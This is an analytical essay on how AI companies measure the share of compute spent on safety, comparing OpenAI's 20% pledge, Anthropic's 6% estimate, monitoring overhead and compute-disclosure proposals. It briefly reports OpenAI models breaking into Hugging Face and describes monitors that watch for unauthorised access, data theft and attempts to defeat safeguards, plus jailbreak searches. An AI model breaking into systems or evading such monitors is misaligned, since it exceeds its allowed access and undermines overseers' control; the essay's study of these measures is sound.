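4. Check that the result matters. Either a threshold set beforehand could stop or restrict a release or internal use, or the method or findings will be useful for other models. If neither is true, the run is a product cost.
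5. Look for a second job. If the run also checks a feature that customers will use, or provides reassurance they would pay for, it is mixed. Otherwise it is safety work.

A legal duty or commercial motive for a test run doesn't affect whether it counts as safety work. The person classifying the run should label it as legally required or not, and estimate the extra effort for the company's testing programme as a whole. A new law can then change a run's label without changing whether it counts as safety work.

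| Run | Usual class |
|---|---|
| A: dangerous-capability evaluation without safeguards | Safety work |
| B: red teaming of the safeguards | Mixed |
| C: tests for deception and other misaligned behaviour | Safety work, or mixed if the test also checks reliability for customers |
| D: regression tests | Product cost, but replays of known jailbreaks are mixed |
| E: general capability benchmarks | Product cost |
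| F: research to build new tests | Safety work, listed separately as research |

The mixed class needs rules, or companies will put every run that is hard to classify into it. They should name both purposes for each mixed run and list its GPU-hours on a separate line. Splitting the hours evenly between safety and product would be arbitrary, even though it would look precise.

Better records can make the mixed class smaller. If a red team spends one week looking for jailbreaks that unlock help with biological weapons and another trying to make a customer-service bot swear, the first week is close to pure safety work and the second is a product cost. A search for universal jailbreaks, like the one OpenAI ran on GPT-5.6, is much harder to split because one successful attack can get past both kinds of protection. Such searches can take far more compute than a set of benchmarks, so the mixed class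 may well account for the most compute of the three.

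## What AI companies have counted as safety compute

The best-known figures for safety compute come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and none of them shows how much of the compute went to testing. OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20% of a portion of its compute to safety. In August 2026 it reported that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute of certain runs, and a month later Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its R&D compute. These percentages aren't directly comparable because each has a different numerator, denominator and period.

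### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made its pledge in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", according to Kahn's (2024) Fortune investigation, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power...*. Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team.

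The 20% is therefore a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, excluding later purchases. The timing is much less clear. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth.

The reading makes a big difference because AI companies grow so fast. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year. If OpenAI used 100 units of compute in the first year of the pledge, all of it secured by July 2023, and tripled its use each year after that, it would use 4,000 units over the four years.

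| Reading of the pledge | Units for safety over four years | Share of all compute used |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of everything the company uses | 800 | 20% |
| 20% of the July 2023 amount, every year | 80 | 2% |
| 20% of the July 2023 amount, spread over four years | 20 | 0.5% |

Some people took the pledge to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's compute. Shapira wrote that same month, in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, that OpenAI would dedicate 20% of its compute to the Superalignment team. This omits the pledge's July 2023 limit and assumes that all the pledged compute would go to one team.

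Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It got only a share of the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. The sources were anonymous, but Leike had already complained in public that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's questions. The company disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024.

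The New Yorker returned to the subject in April 2026 with an investigation of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary that appears to draw on the investigation, puts the team's actual allocation at 1% to 2%, often on the oldest hardware. It doesn't specify whether that is a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 or of what it had when the allocation was made, which was probably much more.

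An allocation of 1% or 2% in the first year could be consistent with the pledge, since OpenAI could have planned to provide most of the compute in the fourth year. But the team no longer existed by then, so if the pledge was to the team, OpenAI broke it.

In a letter to US senators in the summer of 2024, OpenAI described the pledge as a commitment to "AI safety" that had always applied to "safety efforts happening across our company, not just to a specific team". Altman posted much the same on social media. The company added that it was still upholding the commitment but did not say how much compute it had used so far.

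OpenAI was partly right, because in its 2023 announcement it called the new team its chief research bet but also said it expected many teams to contribute. However, the announcement set the compute aside for aligning superintelligent AI, while the 2024 letter set it aside for AI safety in general. This change matters more to whether testing counts than the dispute over which team should have received the compute. Searching for jailbreaks in a model about to go on sale contributes little to controlling a future superintelligence, but it is plainly safety work. Under the 2024 wording, OpenAI could count that search, its dangerous-capability evaluations and perhaps its misuse filters towards the same 20%.

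OpenAI was also changing what its safety staff worked on. After Leike resigned, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that Kahn read as putting much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical work to make future models safe. If testing grew while long-term research shrank, total safety compute under the wider definition might not change.

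OpenAI would still need to do a lot of testing to fill the pledge. Suppose it had secured the equivalent of 50,000 A100 chips by July 2023. On the smallest reading, 5% a year, the pledge comes to 2,500 chips running for four years, or about 88 million GPU-hours. The jailbreak search for GPT-5.6, at 700,000 GPU-hours, would cover 0.8% of that. OpenAI would need about 125 such searches to meet the pledge with red teaming alone, though it could meet it much sooner by also counting every other kind of safety-related run.

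The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep the promise as the company now describes it. To check, an outsider would need to know how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, how it spread the 20% over the four years, and which runs it counted toward it.

### Anthropic's estimate of 6%

Anthropic's estimate has a clearer denominator, its R&D compute, and covers a definite period, 13 to 20 July 2026. The numerator is safety research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the figures. Anthropic left out work that makes models both safer and more capable, as well as the separate compute that runs its safety classifiers. It called the estimate conservative because of these exclusions.

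Neither IT之家 nor EconoTimes reports how Anthropic classified evaluations and red teaming, and the exclusions don't settle the question. Excluding work that also improves capabilities would probably remove general benchmarks (E), and it might remove a hard biology test if engineers also use the results to improve the model. But it wouldn't remove a jailbreak search (B), which does little to make the model more capable. Whether that search counts depends on how strictly Anthropic applies the word "research".

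So the 6% could mean at least two things. If Anthropic counted only research, including research on new tests (F), the figure leaves out the compute for gating tests. If Anthropic also counted its gating tests, the share for research alone is below 6%, perhaps well below. A reader comparing Anthropic with a company that counts all its testing would want to adjust the figure upwards in the first case, but much less or not at all in the second.

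A single week is also a poor sample of testing, which is concentrated before releases. If a company spends 6% of its R&D compute on release tests during the eight weeks of the year before its launches and 1% in the other weeks, its average for the year is about 1.8%. A figure from a quiet week would understate that average by almost half, and one from a pre-launch week would more than triple it. Long-running research is steadier, so a one-week figure is more reliable if it excludes release tests.

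News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. IT之家 reports that safety research took about 12% of the compute used for AI-driven R&D, meaning research that AI systems carry out. That would suggest that AI systems doing research at Anthropic devote a larger share of their compute to safety than the company as a whole does. EconoTimes reports that AI-driven R&D took about 12% of all R&D compute, which would not be a safety share. Until the discrepancy is resolved, 12% can't be reliably quoted as Anthropic's safety share under a different definition.

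Counting the same work, safety's share of all Anthropic's compute must be lower than 6%, because the company also uses a great many chips to serve customers. According to You, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to just under $10 billion for July to September 2026. If half of that went to R&D, and safety work used 6% of R&D compute all quarter, as it did in July, it would have cost about $300 million, or 3% of the total. Including the classifiers would raise that share, possibly by a lot, because their compute use grows with customer traffic.

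Anthropic warned against treating the share as a measure of its total effort on safety, because safety research usually needs much less compute than training a leading model. For example, a small team might spend months studying why a model lies and use less compute than one large training run uses in a day. A company that wanted a higher share could also choose safety projects that use a lot of compute, such as automated red teaming, over better ones that don't.

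Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic published its compute allocation partly because compute is one of the easiest inputs to verify. Total compute is easier to verify than the part spent on safety. An auditor can check from the logs that a job ran on 1,000 chips for a week, but has to judge whether the job was safety research. Anthropic describes the measurements as prototypes and says that comparisons between companies would need a common method and independent checks. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's filing for the share sale to mean that the company will go ahead with its planned outside evaluators whatever other companies do.

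### OpenAI's 20% for monitoring

The 20% that OpenAI reported in August 2026 is unrelated to the pledge. OpenAI expanded its monitoring of models during development after its models broke into Hugging Face and early signs suggested that Astra might reach the top level of the company's cyber-risk scale. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the system. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to larger, more expensive AI investigators. These read the model's actions and available reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is serious and staff can't rule out a real violation within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the run.

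The monitoring system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, it covers every use of the model with tools. OpenAI estimates that the system uses compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored" and says the figure varies a lot between workloads.

This monitoring differs from a pre-release test because it covers whatever the model is doing, including work unrelated to a launch, and is meant to catch harm as it happens. But the two overlap in the accounts, because many of the monitored runs are themselves tests. If a cyber evaluation uses 100,000 GPU-hours of inference, monitoring it would add about 20,000. Those hours should have their own line in an inventory of test runs. Otherwise one company will include them in the test's total and another won't, and their figures for the same test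 will differ by a fifth.

The 20% is relative to the inference being monitored, so monitoring takes a smaller share of the company's total compute. Suppose a reinforcement learning run uses 100,000 GPU-hours, with 60,000 going to the model's attempts at tasks and 40,000 to updating its weights. Only the attempts are inference, so monitoring would take about 12,000 GPU-hours, equal to 12% of the run. If OpenAI used a million GPU-hours in the same period, including monitoring, and monitored only this run, monitoring would take about 1.2% of the company's compute.

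eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reported the figure correctly but then incorrectly described it as "a fifth of an advanced computing cluster". Even a cluster that ran only monitored inference would use only a sixth of its compute for monitoring, because adding 20 units of monitoring to 100 units of work makes 120.

A spokesperson described the monitoring as an internal research cost, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. That would make it R&D compute. OpenAI could also count it towards the 2023 pledge, since it would fit easily under "safety efforts happening across our company". Anthropic also monitors its own agents. IT之家 reported that in August its system checked more than a billion of the agents' decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, but it is unclear from the report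 whether the 6% includes the compute for those checks.

OpenAI also responded to the break-in by pausing reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and putting its largest planned run on hold, which compute figures would not measure well. A pause uses no compute, so it adds nothing to the numerator of a safety share, but it shrinks the denominator. If safety work takes 6 units out of 100 and the company suspends a run that would have used 20, the share rises to 7.5% with no extra safety work. The increase would reflect a real sacrifice in this case, but the share would also rise if a training run finished early or a chip shipment arrived late.

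The table compares the figures.

| Figure | Work counted | Divided by | Period | Testing included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pledge, 2023 wording | Aligning superintelligent AI | Compute secured by July 2023 | Four years | Not stated; release tests fit poorly |
| OpenAI's pledge, 2024 wording | Safety work across the company | Compute secured by July 2023 | "Multi-year" | Not stated; the wording allows it |
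| Anthropic's estimate | Safety research, without dual-purpose work or classifiers | R&D compute | 13 to 20 July 2026 | Not stated |
| OpenAI's monitoring | Watching models that use tools | Inference compute being monitored | Estimate from August 2026 | No, but it covers the monitoring of tests |

### Anthropic's share filing

American accounting rules require a company to disclose only its total R&D expense, so Anthropic did not have to report safety or testing separately when it filed to sell shares in October 2026. R&D World puts the company's R&D for the first half of 2026 at $9.74 billion.

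Multiplying that by 6% gives $584 million, a very unreliable estimate of what Anthropic spent on safety in those six months. R&D expense includes salaries as well as compute, and safety research probably takes a larger share of the staff than of the chips. The 6% also comes from a week after the half-year had ended.

Mowshowitz lists ten main points from the filing, including figures for cash, profit and compute commitments but none for safety spending. A list of ten points is weak evidence about such a long document, but he writes a lot about AI safety and would probably have highlighted a line item for it if he had found one. He also says the filing came too soon after the end of the third quarter to include full results for it, and he expects an amendment to add them.

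The compute commitments total roughly $800 billion. If half of that pays for R&D, each percentage point of R&D compute is worth $4 billion. A company with commitments of that size could therefore add billions to its apparent safety spending by counting a few large groups of test runs as safety spending instead of product cost.

### How the denominator changes the share

Two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed more about compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, by reporting their spending on R&D compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used those reports to estimate how much of that spending went to final training runs, the ones that produce a released model. They converted the number of operations used to train each model into chip-hours with an assumed efficiency, and multiplied by an assumed rental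 price. They compared the results with Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI.

Final training runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. Most of the rest went to scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Denain and Wu don't list testing separately, so the companies' spending on it is probably included in the other R&D, or in inference if the tests ran on the systems that serve customers.

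People often compare the cost of testing with the cost of training a model, which makes testing look bigger than it does next to all R&D compute. If OpenAI had spent $50 million on testing in 2024, that would have been about 10% of the roughly $500 million it spent on final training runs, but only 1% of its $5 billion of R&D compute. The table assumes that each company spent a tenth as much on testing as on final training.

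| Company | R&D compute spending | Final runs as a share of it | Testing as a share of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 1.2% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 2.3% |

MiniMax would appear to care more than twice as much about testing as OpenAI, although both did the same amount of testing in proportion to the models they trained. The difference would come entirely from how much each company experimented. Denain and Wu suggest that a company behind the leaders can copy what already works and skip some of the experiments. If they are right, followers will tend to report higher testing shares than leaders for the same amount of testing. They acknowledge that the evidence is thin, because it covers only three companies, and one of them, Z.ai, doesn't fit the pattern well.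 MiniMax's share for final training also depends heavily on its video models, and falls to about 12% without their training runs.

R&D totals can have gaps too. Z.ai's figure covers what it paid outside suppliers for computing and leaves out hardware it owns. If a company ran its tests on rented chips and some of its training on chips it owned, a total like Z.ai's would overstate the share that went to testing. Lifland (2026) proposes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that auditors check how companies divide their compute between AI R&D, safety R&D and outside customers, which should expose such gaps.

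A company that reports its safety share in GPU-hours will tend to show a higher figure for testing than one that reports the same work in FLOP. Experiments usually get fewer operations out of each chip-hour than a final training run does, because jobs fail and chips sit idle between them, and tests with agents are often inefficient in the same way. Denain and Wu measured money, and by that measure OpenAI's final training runs took 9.6% of the spending. If its other R&D was half as efficient as those runs, they took about 17.5% of the operations.

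## What outside raters and proposed disclosure rules count

The companies' own figures can't be compared, and the organisations that grade them on safety don't count compute. These raters judge the quality of the tests or of the promises to test. Most of the researchers who do want to count compute want to slow AI development, so their proposed rules are better at detecting capability work disguised as something else than at measuring safety effort.

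### Testing in the AI Safety Index

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index. For the summer edition, seven outside experts read the evidence the institute had collected up to 3 June and gave companies a letter grade in each domain they reviewed. The institute then averaged the grades.

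Most testing falls in the Risk Assessment domain, which covers tests companies have run but not those they have only promised. The domain has six indicators, and the last column of the table is an inference about how much each would add to a company's compute figure.

| Indicator | What earns credit | Likely compute |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Testing for harmful abilities such as cyberattack | Moderate to large |
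| Elicitation | Disclosing how testers brought out those abilities | None for the disclosure, possibly a lot for the work |
| Human uplift trials | Controlled experiments on whether AI makes people better at causing harm | Small, because people do most of the work |
| Independent review | Having outside experts check the company's evaluations | Small, unless they rerun the tests |
| External testing before release | Giving unaffiliated experts meaningful access to the model | Moderate to large |
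| Bug bounties | Rewarding outsiders who find safety flaws | Small |

None of the 37 indicators measures spending or compute. The institute relies mainly on public information, and says it can't assess how much companies invest in protecting their models' weights because they rarely disclose it. Companies rarely disclose test compute either. Anthropic's 6% figure is an exception, but it covers a week in July, after the institute had stopped collecting evidence.

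The index also scores developing tests separately from running them. Published research on dangerous-capability evaluations earns credit in another domain, Existential Safety, under an indicator for technical safety research. A company that builds a new biology test and then runs it on its next model can therefore earn credit in one domain for building the test and in the other for running it. Scores on public safety benchmarks count toward a third domain, Current Harms, regardless of the effort behind them.

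Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+ for Risk Assessment. OpenAI ranked slightly ahead of the other two because it had a broader set of evaluations and worked with a wider range of outside testers. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The overall grade is an average of six domains, so raising Risk Assessment from a C to a B would add only about 0.17 points to the overall score, on a scale where a C is worth 2 and a B is worth 3.

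### Rating the promises

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the documents in which twelve developers explain how they will manage severe risks. A company can earn points for testing only by committing to it in its document. The median score is about 18%, and a company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would get 54%. The commitments are often so vague that an outsider can't predict what a company would decide or check whether it kept its word.

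SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, also rates companies' safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute, which uses SaferAI's indicators in its own Safety Frameworks domain, says SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026. SaferAI treats red teaming as one way to identify risks, and it also expects companies to set measurable thresholds that trigger specific responses. Its four headings are risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance, none of which is about money or computing power.

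A company could run a million GPU-hours of excellent tests and still score poorly in this kind of rating because its framework doesn't say which result would stop a release. It could also score well with a carefully written framework and very little testing.

### Quality and cost can point in opposite directions

Suppose one company uses 50,000 GPU-hours on a biological-weapons evaluation. It elicits the model's abilities thoroughly, publishes its methods and gives outside experts a month with the model. Another company uses 500,000 GPU-hours to rerun public benchmarks on every checkpoint and reports the results in a short table. The institute's reviewers would almost certainly prefer the first company's testing, but the second would have ten times as much safety compute under a broad safety share, which counts every test run as safety work.

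The grade is more useful for deciding whether a company understands its model's dangers, but it is a poor measure of what the company gave up to find out, which is what someone judging safety investment wants to know. It also depends on disclosure. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company does little or just publishes little, and five of the nine companies answered its survey. A company may be able to improve its grade by writing more about the tests it already runs, but not simply by using more chips.

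### Estimating safety effort from publications

Some people have tried to estimate safety effort without the companies' help, by counting what the companies publish. For *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, Finke used a program to collect the titles of 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. A Google model estimated from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a trend for each company.

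OpenAI's safety share was rising and DeepMind's was rising slightly, while Anthropic's was clearly falling. Finke called this an accurate measurement of something with a doubtful connection to the real question. The method gives a short blog post the same weight as a year-long project. Readers also found that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment site that the program didn't search, so the decline may be partly or wholly an error. They also noted that DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to chatbots, which lowers its safety share.

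The most serious objection, from a commenter, was that leading companies rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable. Finke had expected successful results to be published after about six months, but the commenter thought only private data could answer the question. If the commenter is right, published work will usually overstate the safety share. Suppose a company publishes 8 of its 10 safety projects and 12 of its 90 capability projects. Safety makes up 10% of its projects but 40% of its publications.

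Counting publications is an even worse way to measure testing. Researchers may publish a paper on a new method for detecting deception, but they won't publish another each time they run it. OpenAI, for example, reported its jailbreak search for GPT-5.6 in a system card rather than a paper. A publication count might therefore include research on new tests (F) but would miss nearly all the compute used for gating tests (A to C).

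### Dean and Larsen's compute log

In November 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed that companies count the compute itself. Companies would first publish regular, audited figures on how they use their compute, then shift compute away from making models more capable, a policy known as pacing. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capability work from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and say they aren't very confident in any given detail.

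The first step is to log every job. Each entry lists the GPU-hours, the chip type, the time and the person or account responsible. It also classifies the job as R&D, external inference (serving customers), internal inference or monitoring. For inference jobs, the entry also lists the model, the number of tokens processed and whether the output later feeds into training. It usually includes a transcript, unless the company has agreed not to keep the data. For monitoring jobs, the entry identifies the job being monitored, so an auditor could see how much of a company's monitoring, such as OpenAI's extra 20%, went to watching tests.

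Evaluations go under internal inference, as do the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. This would let auditors read what the testers asked and how the model answered. However, none of the listed fields records why someone ran the job, so an auditor could read a thousand questions about viruses and still not know whether a bad score would have stopped the release. The types also seem hard to separate in practice. The illustrated log lists a 12,400 GPU-hour job as R&D, though the job uses a file called "evals.py". It also uses a set of reinforcement learning environments, so it may be part test and part training.

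The second step is to sort the jobs into capability and non-capability work, using both AI and human reviewers. Capability work covers anything with "any positive capabilities effects", even if it also improves safety. Other definitions in the same proposal are looser. Internal inference counts as safety work if it has no "significant" effect on capabilities, and non-capability R&D may have a "minimal" effect. A test that slightly helps engineers improve capabilities would be capability work under the first definition and safety work under the others.

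Dean and Larsen accept that a crisp definition is hard to write, but think the exact line matters little as long as companies can't use non-capability compute to make models much more capable. That is reasonable for a cap on capability work, but less so for a measure of the share of compute spent on safety. In their example, capability work takes 66% of a company's compute and non-capability research takes 4%. Moving tests that use 1% of the company's compute from capability work to non-capability research would only lower the capability figure to 65%, but would raise the research figure to 5%, an increase of a quarter.

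### The example disclosure

The table shows Dean and Larsen's made-up company before and after pacing.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that later feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capability R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The disclosure has no separate line for internal inference. Evaluations presumably go in one of the two R&D lines, depending on whether they help capabilities, so the public couldn't tell from the disclosure how much compute went to testing. Someone could get that number from the log.

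Non-capability R&D nearly triples as a share of all compute. Its share of R&D compute rises more, from about 6% to 37%, because capability R&D falls by 45 percentage points.

The disclosure, which might come out every two weeks, would include short descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capability projects. The company would pick them at random, with each project's chance proportional to the compute it used. If a jailbreak search used a tenth of the non-capability compute, it would have about a 96% chance of appearing in a sample of 30. A test battery that used 1% would have a 26% chance. Readers could then see whether the biggest "safety" projects were research or release tests, but they wouldn't see any test that the company had classified as capability work.

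### What the audit can and can't verify

An outside auditor would check the figures. Lifland, who proposed such disclosures a week earlier, says the auditor has to confirm that the compute it can see was used as claimed, and that the company isn't using other compute the auditor can't see.

Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, since companies would be under strong pressure to get around it. They estimate that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under that pressure. If this means 6% of a company's total compute, auditors could easily confirm that capability work had fallen from 66% to 20%. But the error would be larger than the 4% that the example company uses for non-capability research, so an audit good enough to enforce a cap might not show whether a company had doubled its safety research or done none.

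Dean and Larsen worry most about two loopholes, which are using compute outside the company and labelling capability work as something else. Companies can do both without anyone deliberately lying, because people tend to interpret a rule in the way that suits their target. Dean and Larsen want companies to state explicitly that they aren't doing either. They would start by putting the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later put it in financial disclosures or another channel where misreporting carries real liability.

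### Westover and Sheffield's categories

Westover and Sheffield published their definition of capabilities activities on the same day, also with pacing in mind. They sort work by type of activity, rather than by whether it makes models more capable, as Dean and Larsen's rule does. They want reasonable experts to agree on how to classify a job even if they disagree about how much it helps capabilities. Two of the categories outside capabilities are "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development".

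When a case is doubtful, they would rather call it capability work, because they think miscounting a harmless safety project does less damage than letting a capability project escape the limit. They also consider activities that use very little compute too small to worry about, which would cover many routine tests but not the largest jailbreak searches.

Companies will usually want to count borderline work as safety, but this definition tends to exclude it, so the safety figure it produces is closer to a minimum than a best estimate. Anthropic's conservative 6% is also biased low.

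### How each proposal would classify the six runs

Dean and Larsen explicitly place evaluations under internal inference and count inference that serves capability research as capability work. The other entries in the table are inferences from the general rules, and some may not match the proposals' intent.

| Run | Dean and Larsen | Westover and Sheffield |
|---|---|---|
| A: dangerous-capability evaluation without safeguards | Internal inference, probably safety; capability work if the elicitation also improves the model | Probably narrow safety, but doubtful if elicitation involves a lot of training |
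| B: red teaming of the safeguards | Internal inference, probably safety | Probably narrow safety |
| C: tests for deception and other misaligned behaviour | Internal inference; safety, or capability work if the results make agents more useful | Probably narrow safety, unless the test also guides general training |
| D: regression tests | Internal inference; capability work if the results guide further training | Perhaps narrow product development |
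| E: general capability benchmarks | Internal inference, capability work when they guide model development | Probably capability work |
| F: research to build new tests | R&D, non-capability if the benefit to capabilities is minimal | Probably narrow safety, unless the tests become training tasks |

The two proposals differ most on tests with small side benefits. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks for the right dose of a drug, a harmless request that could still lead to harm. Training the model to answer such questions more accurately makes it both safer and better at medicine. Under Dean and Larsen's strict wording, the evaluation behind that training is capability work. Westover and Sheffield might classify it as narrow safety or narrow product development, depending on how specialised the training is.

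Neither label depends on whether a test can stop a release. A jailbreak search that blocks a launch and one used only for a research paper would probably both count as non-capability work. The proposals can keep general benchmarks (E) out of a safety figure, but they don't separate tests that can stop a release from safety research, so anyone who wants a research-only share would have to add that distinction.

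### Could strict rules discourage testing?

Under a cap on compute for capabilities, every test that counts as capability work competes with training. Suppose a company has a million GPU-hours and may use 200,000 of them for capabilities. It plans a 20,000-hour dangerous-capability evaluation with thorough elicitation. If the auditor counts the evaluation as capability work because the elicitation also teaches engineers how to get more out of the model, it uses up a tenth of the company's capability allowance. Managers would be tempted to run a weaker test. They might also withhold the results from engineers who could have fixed the problem, so that the run still counted as safety work.

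Westover and Sheffield partly answer this objection when they discuss the simplest possible definition, which counts everything an AI company does as capability work. That definition would meet all their requirements for a workable rule, but they prefer a more complicated one, partly because it leaves companies free to use the rest of their compute to improve safety. Companies would then have no reason to cut tests that clearly fit the narrow safety category. But Westover and Sheffield would consider dropping that category if it proved too hard to judge, and the objection would then apply to almost every test in the table.

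In Dean and Larsen's paced example, non-capability R&D grows from 4% to 11% of all compute, which leaves more room for safety work. That helps jailbreak searches much more than it helps tests with capability benefits. Existing law also protects some tests, because a company that sells in the EU must still run the evaluations its regulators require. The tests most at risk are voluntary ones that measure both danger and performance. Some of these, such as long cyber evaluations with strong elicitation, are among the most informative.

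A regulator could exempt gating tests from the cap. Companies would then want to call their experiments gating tests, so the regulator would need to define the term strictly.

### Minimum safety shares need a definition too

A rule that caps capability work has to define that work, and a rule that sets a minimum share for safety has to define safety work. Gan's economic model illustrates how much the definition of safety work matters. Its imaginary company starts by giving 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, with no separate category for testing.

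Gan divides the risk of catastrophe into a risk that accumulates each month an AI model of a given ability is in use and a risk that comes with each step up in ability. A gating test that keeps one dangerous AI model from being used would fit most naturally as a cut in the monthly risk at that level, with no effect on later levels. So if the company spent 2 of its 5 percentage points on routine release tests, only 3 would go toward building the knowledge that lowers later risks in Gan's model. Counting the tests as safety research would understate those risks.

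The definition might change Gan's answer about where the compute for more safety research should come from. Taking it from capability research becomes the cheaper option once that research uses more than about 64% of total compute, even if customers could use all the compute it frees at the end. Gan notes that, according to one leading company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. But that share can include safety research, testing and monitoring. If those made up 10 of the 73 percentage points, capability research would be at 63%, just below the threshold, other things being equal.

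Gan also considers capability spillover, where safety work makes models more capable. Without spillover, a regulator that has to fix a constant safety share before it knows how well safety research works loses little by committing early. With spillover, the same share may cost more or less than the regulator expected, which is a good reason to report dual-purpose tests separately.

The demand for a 25% minimum is much less formal. In the LessWrong post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) asks companies to give a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmarks into one number, and GPT-6 Astra scored 169 on it. As a deliberate simplification, ptd assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points, which would make a model at 205 about 150 times as dangerous as Astra.

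The 25% figure comes from nuclear power. At the lower end, plants often spend 20% to 30% of their capital costs on safety, and ptd takes the midpoint. But those costs include equipment and procedures that keep the particular plant safe, and much of this is closer to safeguards and testing than to research. By that analogy, AI companies could count release tests and misuse filters towards the 25%. In Dean and Larsen's example before pacing, non-capability research and safeguard classifiers together take 8%, so the company would need another 17 points, some of which could come from extra release tests. If only research counted, it would need another 21.

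## How counting all testing as safety inflates the share, and how to report it

A company that has to reach a minimum safety share can do more safety research, run more tests, or start counting tests it already runs as safety. The effect of each is easiest to see in a hypothetical company with round numbers.

In its first year the company uses 1,000 units of R&D compute. Safety research other than building tests takes 40 units, and research to build new tests (F) takes 5. Dangerous-capability evaluations (A) take 10, red teaming of the safeguards (B) 10, tests for deception and other misaligned behaviour (C) 5, regression tests (D) 20 and general capability benchmarks (E) 30. The other 880 units go to making models more capable. Serving customers and checking their traffic for misuse takes another 1,000 units, for a total of 2,000.

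| What the company counts as safety work | Units | Share of R&D compute | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research, including F | 45 | 4.5% | 2.25% |
| The same plus A to C | 70 | 7.0% | 3.5% |
| The same plus D | 90 | 9.0% | 4.5% |
| The same plus E | 120 | 12.0% | 6.0% |

Every row describes the same company in the same year. A newspaper could truthfully report that safety takes 4.5% of the company's compute, whether it counted safety research alone as a share of R&D compute or safety research and every test except the benchmarks as a share of all compute. The benchmarks add more to the total than A, B and C together, although they are the least clearly safety work.

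The range widens if the company also counts the classifiers that check customers' traffic. If they use 80 of the 1,000 units outside R&D, adding those to the 120 units gives 200, which is 20% of R&D compute. This calculation is wrong because R&D compute doesn't include the classifiers' 80 units, but a reader who saw only the percentage couldn't know that.

### More testing, less research

In its second year, the company cuts safety research other than test-building from 40 units to 30 and doubles the tests in A to E from 75 units to 150. F stays at 5 units, and total R&D compute stays at 1,000.

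| Share of R&D compute | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Research only | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Research plus A to C | 7.0% | 8.5% |
| Research plus A to D | 9.0% | 12.5% |
| Broad share | 12.0% | 18.5% |

The broad share rises by more than half while safety research falls by 22%. Someone who saw only the 18.5% figure would praise the company, even though that year it cut the work most likely to make later models safer.

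Part of the rise is real, because the company took 65 units from capability research and the public gained if the extra tests found dangerous flaws. But 50 of the 75 extra units of testing went to regression tests and benchmarks, which mostly benefit customers.

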